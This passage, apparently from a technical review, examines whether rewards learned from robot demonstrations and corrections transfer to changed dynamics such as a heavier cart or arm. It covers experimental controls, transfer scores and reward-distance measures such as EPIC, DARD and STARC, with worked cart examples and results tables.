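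A reward learned under one set of dynamics did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns, although the robot with the reward could retrain for each new set and the cloned policy stayed the same. Villin and colleagues attribute the poor results with one set to the second term of their bound. The cart example helps explain how this can make retraining worse than copying. The cost x² + 4u² + 6xu has t = 3 and fits the lessons at mass 1 perfectly, so its error has no effect at that mass. At mass 4, a robot retrained on it acts as if effort had a weight of 3.25. Its true cost is then 5.24, compared with 4.85 for copying the old pushes and a lowest possible cost of 4.53.

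Cloning may also have had an advantage in these problems because their rewards depended directly on the action. A policy that copies a well-rewarded action can still receive reward even if the action leads to a different state.

### Mazes that nobody can solve

In the second experiment, the robot could choose from 100 mazes with 49 cells each. The expert earned rewards for waiting at any of three goals. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60, since it spent its first 33 demonstrations cycling.

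The warm-up also didn't help in the irregular random problems, where using it for a third of the demonstrations raised regret by about 15%. The proof requires the warm-up, but the paper suggests that the method may tend to find uncovered directions without it, and leaves a better guarantee to future work.

About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, yet the active method often chose them. If the expert has open space to move in but can't reach a goal, it wanders at random. This shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another, which a direct walk to a goal would not show. An unsolvable maze is uninformative only when the walls leave the expert no real choices, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described all such mazes as giving no information.

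This may not hold for human teachers. When no action is better than another, a simulated expert chooses each with equal probability, which matches the robot's model. A person might instead stop, explore the walls or repeatedly try to reach the goal, and the robot could mistake habit or frustration for a preference.

### Questions for one robot about another

Sometimes people can teach a reward on only one robot but want to use it on another. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for choosing questions in this situation. A standard method asks the person to compare the two motions expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters, but some of those parameters may make no difference on the second robot. The paper's method instead chooses the question whose answer should make the remaining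 possible rewards agree most closely about the second robot's motions.

They tested this on a simulated feeding task. The questions showed motions of a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for a Jaco arm. Simulated answers agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. The new method learned rewards that agreed better with the true one on the Jaco arm by all three measures, over 100 random seeds with 20 possible spoon positions.

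The unknown reward was the distance from the spoon to a goal, which means the same thing on either arm. Ellis and colleagues compared the rewards directly and did not train the Jaco arm to use them. Choosing better questions can't teach the learner anything that no available comparison on the first robot shows, such as the value of t when all runs of a cart of mass 1 have the same start and end. Ellis and colleagues note that their approach also applies to corrections, given a model of how people make them. The same limit would hold for corrections.

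### Correcting the surroundings

Ngui and colleagues let a person correct the robot by editing its environment, such as by moving the laptop instead of the robot arm, which changes the conditions of teaching. Because the robot's motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the correction. Edits can also express preferences that moving the robot can't, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

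In another experiment, the researchers taught the robot when a preference does not apply. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They corrected it while it carried the open cup, then gave an equal number of examples with the closed cup in which every position was equally good. Two models that represented the scene as a network of objects learned to give the closed cup almost no penalty. A model with no information about the cup's lid learned the same penalty for both cups.

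These edits changed the scene, not the robot's masses or friction. A similar correction for dynamics might fix the planned motion and have the person change the load until the motion is no longer acceptable. That could show whether the person wants a heavily loaded arm to move more slowly, but Ngui and colleagues did not test this kind of correction.

### Which masses, how many and at what cost

A learner gets almost five times as much information from a cart of mass 4 as from one of mass 2. This suggests that it helps to choose masses that are far apart when teaching by demonstration.

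The best environment may be different for someone teaching by corrections, because most people step in only when they see something wrong. A robot with the entangled reward does only 3% worse than the best at mass 2 and 7% worse at mass 4, so the person might let both pass and the robot would learn nothing. At mass 0.25 the cart swings out of control, and the person would certainly correct it. Choosing the environment where the current reward does worst may therefore suit corrections better than choosing the one with the highest curvature near the true reward. In a real workshop, the person would need to teach in simulation or limit the robot's speed and force.

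Two masses are enough for the cart if the person's cost is a weighted sum of x², u² and xu. But suppose the person actually dislikes fast movement, so that their cost is x² + (u/m)². The robot can fit their behaviour at both mass 1 and mass 2 with the cost

x² − 0.5u² − 3xu.

At mass 4, a robot that optimised this reward function could swing between 1 and −1 forever and gain 7 at every step. Teaching at a third mass would reveal the error. If the only features were x² and u², two masses would be enough, because no single pair of weights fits both.

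Changing the robot's load takes time, and so does computing what to teach next. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needed half a day to a day on one machine to choose five environments for a simulated body, and the number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds. Under Villin and colleagues' bound, a teacher can give several demonstrations, up to a certain number, before changing the dynamics, and lose nothing compared with changing them after every demonstration. In their experiments, choosing all the dynamics before teaching began worked nearly as well in the random problems but did worse than cycling in the mazes. A teacher who can't recompute between lessons might therefore do better to work through a few widely spaced masses in turn.

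## Experimental designs and metrics that test for transfer

A robot will eventually encounter masses its teacher didn't use, so the learned reward has to be tested with them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that stays hidden until conditions change. A person likes state A best, then B, then C. The robot learns that A is best but ranks C above B. It goes to A, as the person wants, but if something blocks the way, it goes to C instead of B.

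A test of transfer has to change the starting states or the dynamics and show that any success came from the learned reward, not from the old policy or an easy task.

### Six versions of the robot

An experimenter who changes a robot's load can test six versions of the robot with the new load. The experimenter should give the four that retrain the same amount of practice.

| What the robot does | What the result can rule out |
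|---|---|
| Replays the recorded motion | If this fails, repeating a motion can't explain another version's success |
| Runs the taught policy unchanged | If this fails, a copied policy can't explain another version's success |
| Retrains on the learned reward with a warm start | Nothing by itself, but comparing it with the next version shows how much the old policy contributes |
| Retrains on the learned reward from scratch | If this succeeds, the old policy can't be the reason |
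| Retrains on the true reward from scratch | If this succeeds, the task is possible and the learning algorithm can do it |
| Retrains on an uninformative reward from scratch | If this fails, the rules of the task can't explain another version's success |

A control policy trained on an uninformative reward is easy to overlook, but it helps show whether success depends on what was learned from the corrections. In many cart-pole tasks, a run ends when the pole falls, so a constant reward of 1 per step can train a policy to keep the pole up without any information from a teacher. A learned reward that happens to be positive everywhere could train a balancing policy for the same reason. A good uninformative reward differs from the learned one only in its content. For example, the experimenter could reverse the direction of a random half of the corrections and run the same learning method on the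 resulting data.

The warm start needs a similar control, in which the taught policy retrains on the uninformative reward. If the policy improves as much as it does on the learned reward, the learned reward contributed little to the improvement. Every version that plans with a model should also have the correct new mass in that model.

### Choosing the starts and the masses

The experiment should test every starting state with every mass, including the taught start and the taught mass. A heavier arm may swing into positions that the corrections didn't cover, so a failure with a new mass could come from that missing coverage rather than from the changed dynamics. Testing new starts with the taught mass helps distinguish these causes. Retraining with the taught start and mass should restore the taught behaviour. If it doesn't, relearning has failed even without a change in start or mass.

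The changes in mass should be large enough for the copied policy to do badly. On the cart from the worked example, the copied policy has a 72% higher cost than the best policy at mass 0.4, but no increase in mass would make the test demanding.

Small gaps also take many runs to measure. Suppose the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 10%, and the experimenter wants the gap between the copied and best rules to be three times its standard error. The experimenter then needs about 180 runs of each rule at mass 2, but only about 6 at mass 0.5.

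The change can also be too large. At mass 0.25, the copied rule sends the cart out of control and its cost reaches about 2,700 after ten steps, compared with a best possible cost of 1.06, so almost any other policy looks excellent by comparison. An experimenter can find a suitable range by running the taught policy at many masses and choosing some above and some below the taught mass. It is best to do this before retraining on the learned reward, so that nobody can pick masses that make the learned reward look good.

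### The share of the gap that the reward closes

A transfer score can express how far retraining gets from the copied policy towards the best one:

score = (cost of copied policy − cost after retraining) / (cost of copied policy − lowest possible cost)

The true reward determines all three costs. A score of 1 means that the retrained policy is optimal, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than the copied one. The entangled reward always scores 0 on the cart, because retraining with it reproduces the copied policy at every mass.

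Assuming mass 2 during teaching gave a weight of 0.553 on x², which is 45% below the true weight of 1. When the robot retrains with this weight and the correct mass, its cost at mass 0.5 is 1.217, compared with 1.464 for the copied rule and 1.207 for the best rule. The score is 0.247/0.257, or 0.96, so the learned reward closes nearly the whole gap between the two rules despite the error in its weight.

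| Mass | Copied rule | Retrained on the learned reward | Best rule | Regret after retraining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.342 | 1.115 | 1.110 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.464 | 1.217 | 1.207 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| 1 (taught) | 1.618 | 1.653 | 1.618 | 0.035 | undefined |
| 2 | 2.645 | 2.645 | 2.562 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.847 | 4.705 | 4.531 | 0.174 | 0.45 |

The same reward scores 0.96 at mass 0.5 and 0 at mass 2. It scores 0 because this weight happens to make the copied rule optimal at exactly that mass. The regret there is only about 3%, and when the gap is that small, the score mostly reflects such coincidences. The score is informative only when the gap is large, so experimenters should report regret alongside it. At the taught mass there is no gap, so they can use only regret.

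Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. The cost x² + 4u² + 6xu scores −1.2 at mass 4, where retraining with it did worse than copying. A score can exceed 1 when the experimenter doesn't know the lowest cost and uses the result of retraining on the true reward instead. This can happen because a learned reward may be easier to optimise than the true one, as Celemin and Kober's rewards seem to have been.

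The transfer score depends on the choice of learning algorithm. For the disabled ant in Fu and colleagues' study, the score is 0.51 if their own result on the true reward counts as the best possible. It falls to 0.16 if Arnob's much higher result is used instead, assuming the two studies measured performance in the same way. Neither score is quite fair, because nobody has a figure for the same learned reward under the stronger algorithm.

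### Telling a bad reward from a failed search

Running a second learning algorithm on both the learned and the true reward would help show whether a poor policy is due to the reward or to the policy search. If one algorithm succeeds on the learned reward and the other fails, the reward can train a good policy and the failing algorithm's search is at fault. If both fail on the learned reward but succeed on the true one, the learned reward is the more likely cause.

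The experimenter can also use the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward, which takes no further training. If this policy scores higher than the one trained on the learned reward, training failed to find the best policy under the learned reward. If it scores lower but does the task better, the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour. Tien and colleagues found this second result in their robot-arm tasks.

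Repeating the retraining with different random seeds measures only the variation due to luck in the search, not the variation due to the teaching. Suppose results have the same standard deviation across different teachers' rewards as across retraining runs on a single reward. With 50 runs on one teacher's reward, the standard error of the average is about 1.01 times that standard deviation. Dividing the 50 runs among ten teachers' rewards, five runs each, reduces it to about 0.35 times. McKinney and colleagues used this kind of design, with a program in place of the teachers.

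### Weights, motions and outcomes

Researchers have used many other measures, and some of them hardly test transfer at all.

| Measure | Definition | Does it depend on the dynamics? | Does it need the true reward? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error | Distance between the learned and true weights, after scaling | No | Yes | Whether the error changes behaviour |
| Trajectory error | Average distance between the robot's motion and the desired one | Yes | It needs the desired motion | Which deviations matter |
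| Regret | How far the robot's true score falls short of the best possible | Yes | Yes | Whether the reward or the search caused the loss |
| Worst-case regret | The largest regret over a stated set of cases | Yes | Yes | Cases outside the set |
| Success rate | Share of runs that reach a goal | Yes | It needs only the goal | How the robot reached the goal |
| Held-out preference accuracy | Share of unseen comparisons that the reward predicts correctly | Only through the motions compared | It needs only people's answers | Behaviour unlike the motions compared |

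Ellis and colleagues regard the weights as the wrong target because many different weights may lead to the same behaviour. Jin and colleagues showed with a pendulum that a small trajectory error under the taught conditions is not evidence that the weights are correct.

Trajectory error is also easy to misuse when the mass changes. From x = 1, the best first step takes a cart of mass 1 to 0.382 but a cart of mass 2 only to 0.610. Comparing the heavier cart with the recorded motion of the lighter one therefore counts its slower, optimal motion as an error. A robot that pushes harder to reproduce the old positions has zero error, even though its cost is 16% above the optimum. The reference motion has to come from the test conditions, either by optimizing the true reward or from a new demonstration.

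"Worst-case regret" has two meanings in this literature. Villin and colleagues look for the dynamics under which a retrained policy does worst. Researchers who study distances between rewards instead keep the dynamics fixed and measure the most true reward that could be lost by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. A robot may never make the worst such switch, so this loss can be much larger than the regret after ordinary retraining.

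Success rates are easy to understand and don't require a complete reward, so they suit tests such as Szot and colleagues' reaching task. But they are a poor measure of whether a robot follows the teacher's preferences, because two arms may both deliver a cup even if one does it in a way that the teacher corrected ten times.

Held-out accuracy is practical because it works with real people, but it can be misleading, as a small example in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) shows. They trained one reward on 200 human preferences between paths through a maze, and another on 4,115 preferences that a program derived from the same 200 by treating similar paths alike. The two rewards predicted unseen preferences almost equally well, with accuracies of 89.6% and 89.3%. After ten minutes of training, the first reward's policies ended at an average distance of 0.90 from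 the goal and the second's at 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third reward had an accuracy of only 84.7%, but its policies ended at 0.63. The most accurate reward therefore produced the policies that ended farthest from the goal. However, each reward had only three training runs, and distance is an imperfect measure in a maze, where the right route may first lead away from the goal.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

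Retraining is slow, and on a real robot it can be dangerous. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance called EPIC, which compares a learned reward with the true one directly. It first converts each reward R to a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E means an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Suppose shaping raises the potential of state s. The reward for leaving s by this action goes down, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

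D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 between equivalent rewards, 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards and 1 between opposite rewards. Its standard form doesn't use the dynamics, so EPIC can reveal differences that have no effect under the taught conditions. The entangled reward is 0.13 from the person's own reward, and the reward with the weight of 0.553 is 0.08 from it. Both distances assume no discounting, transitions from a cart of mass 1, and independent, normally distributed x and u with the same spread.

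EPIC thus detects the entanglement without any change of mass, and it ranks the two rewards sensibly. But it doesn't show how much regret either will cause when the mass changes. At mass 0.5, the entangled reward causes about 25 times as much regret as the other, and at mass 2 they cause exactly the same regret.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between reward functions limits the regret under any dynamics, provided that the transitions used to compute the distance cover those the optimal policies produce. The limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ideal coverage, a distance of 0.1 still allows a regret of 160 times the typical one-step reward, although an endless run is worth only about 100 times that reward. They also show that no distance, however large, guarantees regret in every environment, because even the worst reward function causes none where actions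 make no difference.

Their main experiment used the maze in which Fu and colleagues had moved the wall. A program supplied the feedback as reward labels, preferences or demonstrations. The table gives the EPIC distance, measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour in the original maze, and the average true reward of nine newly trained policies.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Retrained in the old maze | Retrained with the wall moved |
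|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the rewards close to the true one were the only ones that trained good policies. The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward did well, at −5.4, so that reward's failure was another failure of relearning. It also conflicts with Fu and colleagues' report that such rewards transferred in this maze.

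The "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.40 when measured on the mixture of random and expert behaviour, 0.02 on random behaviour alone and less than 0.001 on expert behaviour alone. An expert never goes near the spot, so expert runs can't expose the error.

This may help to explain why EPIC distance predicted almost nothing about benchmark scores in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). For rewards that several methods had revised repeatedly, the rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of simulated tasks and +0.08 on another. But all the transitions came from competent policies, the kind of coverage that failed to detect the mirage. Training also stopped early based on the benchmark score, which may have hidden rewards that do harm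 only after long optimisation.

### Using the dynamics in the distance

EPIC's standard form requires rewards for transitions between randomly chosen states. Many of these transitions are impossible for any robot, and a learned reward may give them arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions.

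In one test, a simulated two-joint arm reached for a target. Policies trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82.3, while those trained on a reward learned from generated preferences scored 32.8. On random behaviour, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for the one learned from labels (0.182), which is the wrong order. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels, although the difference is small for such a large gap in performance.

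DARD is limited as a test of transfer because Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics will stay much the same after learning. An experimenter with a model of a heavier arm could compute DARD for that arm, but the learned reward would then have to score transitions that the original arm may never have made, which is the problem DARD was meant to solve. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as often happens when a robot takes many small steps towards a goal.

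Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove every difference with no effect on the ranking of policies under given dynamics. One version uses the value V of each state under some fixed policy:

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

The final step scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The first step is easy to do by hand for the cart if the fixed policy pushes it straight to the origin. (The cart has infinitely many states and no discounting, so it falls outside the theorems.)

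| Mass | Standard form of the person's reward | Standard form of the entangled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x² − 3u² − 4xu | −x² − 3u² − 4xu |
| 0.5 | −x² − 6u² − 5xu | −x² − 2.76u² − 3.38xu |

The forms are identical at mass 1, so the distance is zero, but they differ at mass 0.5. Someone who computes a STARC distance with the taught dynamics will therefore miss the entanglement. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be tested, which requires a separate calculation for each mass.

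For finite problems, "STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves that a STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, where regret is defined by comparing pairs of policies. The paper also criticises EPIC's guarantee for depending on the overall size of the reward rather than on the difference between the best and worst policies, because a reward can be large while little of it depends on what the robot does.

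In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The test measured regret under the same dynamics that STARC and DARD had used, so EPIC's ability to work without them did not improve its result. On a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the STARC distance from samples, and the estimate for a reward equivalent to the true one was 0.90 instead of 0. Unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart. The estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order, but an experimenter could not have concluded from 0.90 that a reward was safe to use.

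*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines how missing data affect the distances. In an example with eight states, the correct standard form was always about zero. EPIC's formula gave that answer each time when the sample included every transition. The standard deviation of its results was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages that rely more on transitions the robot can make.

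The experiments tested SRRD by using reward distances to identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. On recorded robot-arm tasks with rewards from AIRL, its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 87.1% for EPIC. The experiments did not test whether the distances predict regret under new dynamics, which is a different problem from identifying an agent.

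These distances are also easy to misread. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) found significantly lower EPIC distances for its method than for rival methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, but its distances were still between 0.47 and 0.54, which correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56 with the hand-written reward. On a furniture-assembly task the distance was 0.07, but this compared the learned reward with labels for the stages of the task, and the method had learned from demonstrations divided into stages.

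### When nobody knows the true reward

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such distances when the data include the true rewards, which a person correcting a robot can't supply. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods with each other, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This could be misleading for transfer, because methods that all learned from one mass might share the same entanglement.

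Teaching the robot at two masses and comparing the learned rewards would be more informative. If the learner picks up entangled rewards on the cart, it will learn −x² − 2.62u² − 3.24xu at mass 1 and −x² − 1.64u² − 2.56xu at mass 2. The disagreement shows that something is wrong even when the true reward is unknown. Agreement would be encouraging, although both rewards could still lack a feature that matters at a third mass.

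The teacher whose corrections trained the reward should ultimately judge the behaviour, since someone else may want something different. After the load changes, each teacher could watch the copied policy and the policies retrained on the learned and uninformative rewards, in random order and without knowing which is which. Videos don't show effort, so the teacher would also need to see a force reading or feel the arm working.

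Twelve people, the number in Bobu and colleagues' study of missing features, would often be too few to detect a preference between the copied and retrained behaviour. Suppose each teacher chooses once between the two, and three quarters of all teachers would choose the retrained one. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level has a 39% chance of detecting that preference with 12 teachers and about an 80% chance with 30. Asking each teacher to choose several times would make that teacher's answer more reliable, but it would not be a substitute for recruiting more teachers.

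The experimenter can also count the new corrections that each teacher makes under the test conditions. Jin and colleagues counted corrections during the original teaching. In a transfer test, the robot should first complete a run without learning from the corrections, because otherwise the test soon becomes one of how quickly the robot learns. A second count, with learning switched on, would show how much teaching the old reward saves compared with starting from the designer's initial weights. Half the teachers should begin with the old reward and half with the initial weights, since people get better at correcting a robot as they practise.

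A low number of corrections doesn't prove that the reward is right, because teachers might overlook small losses and some would stop correcting when they got tired. Asking them to rate the final motion as well would help distinguish satisfaction from giving up.
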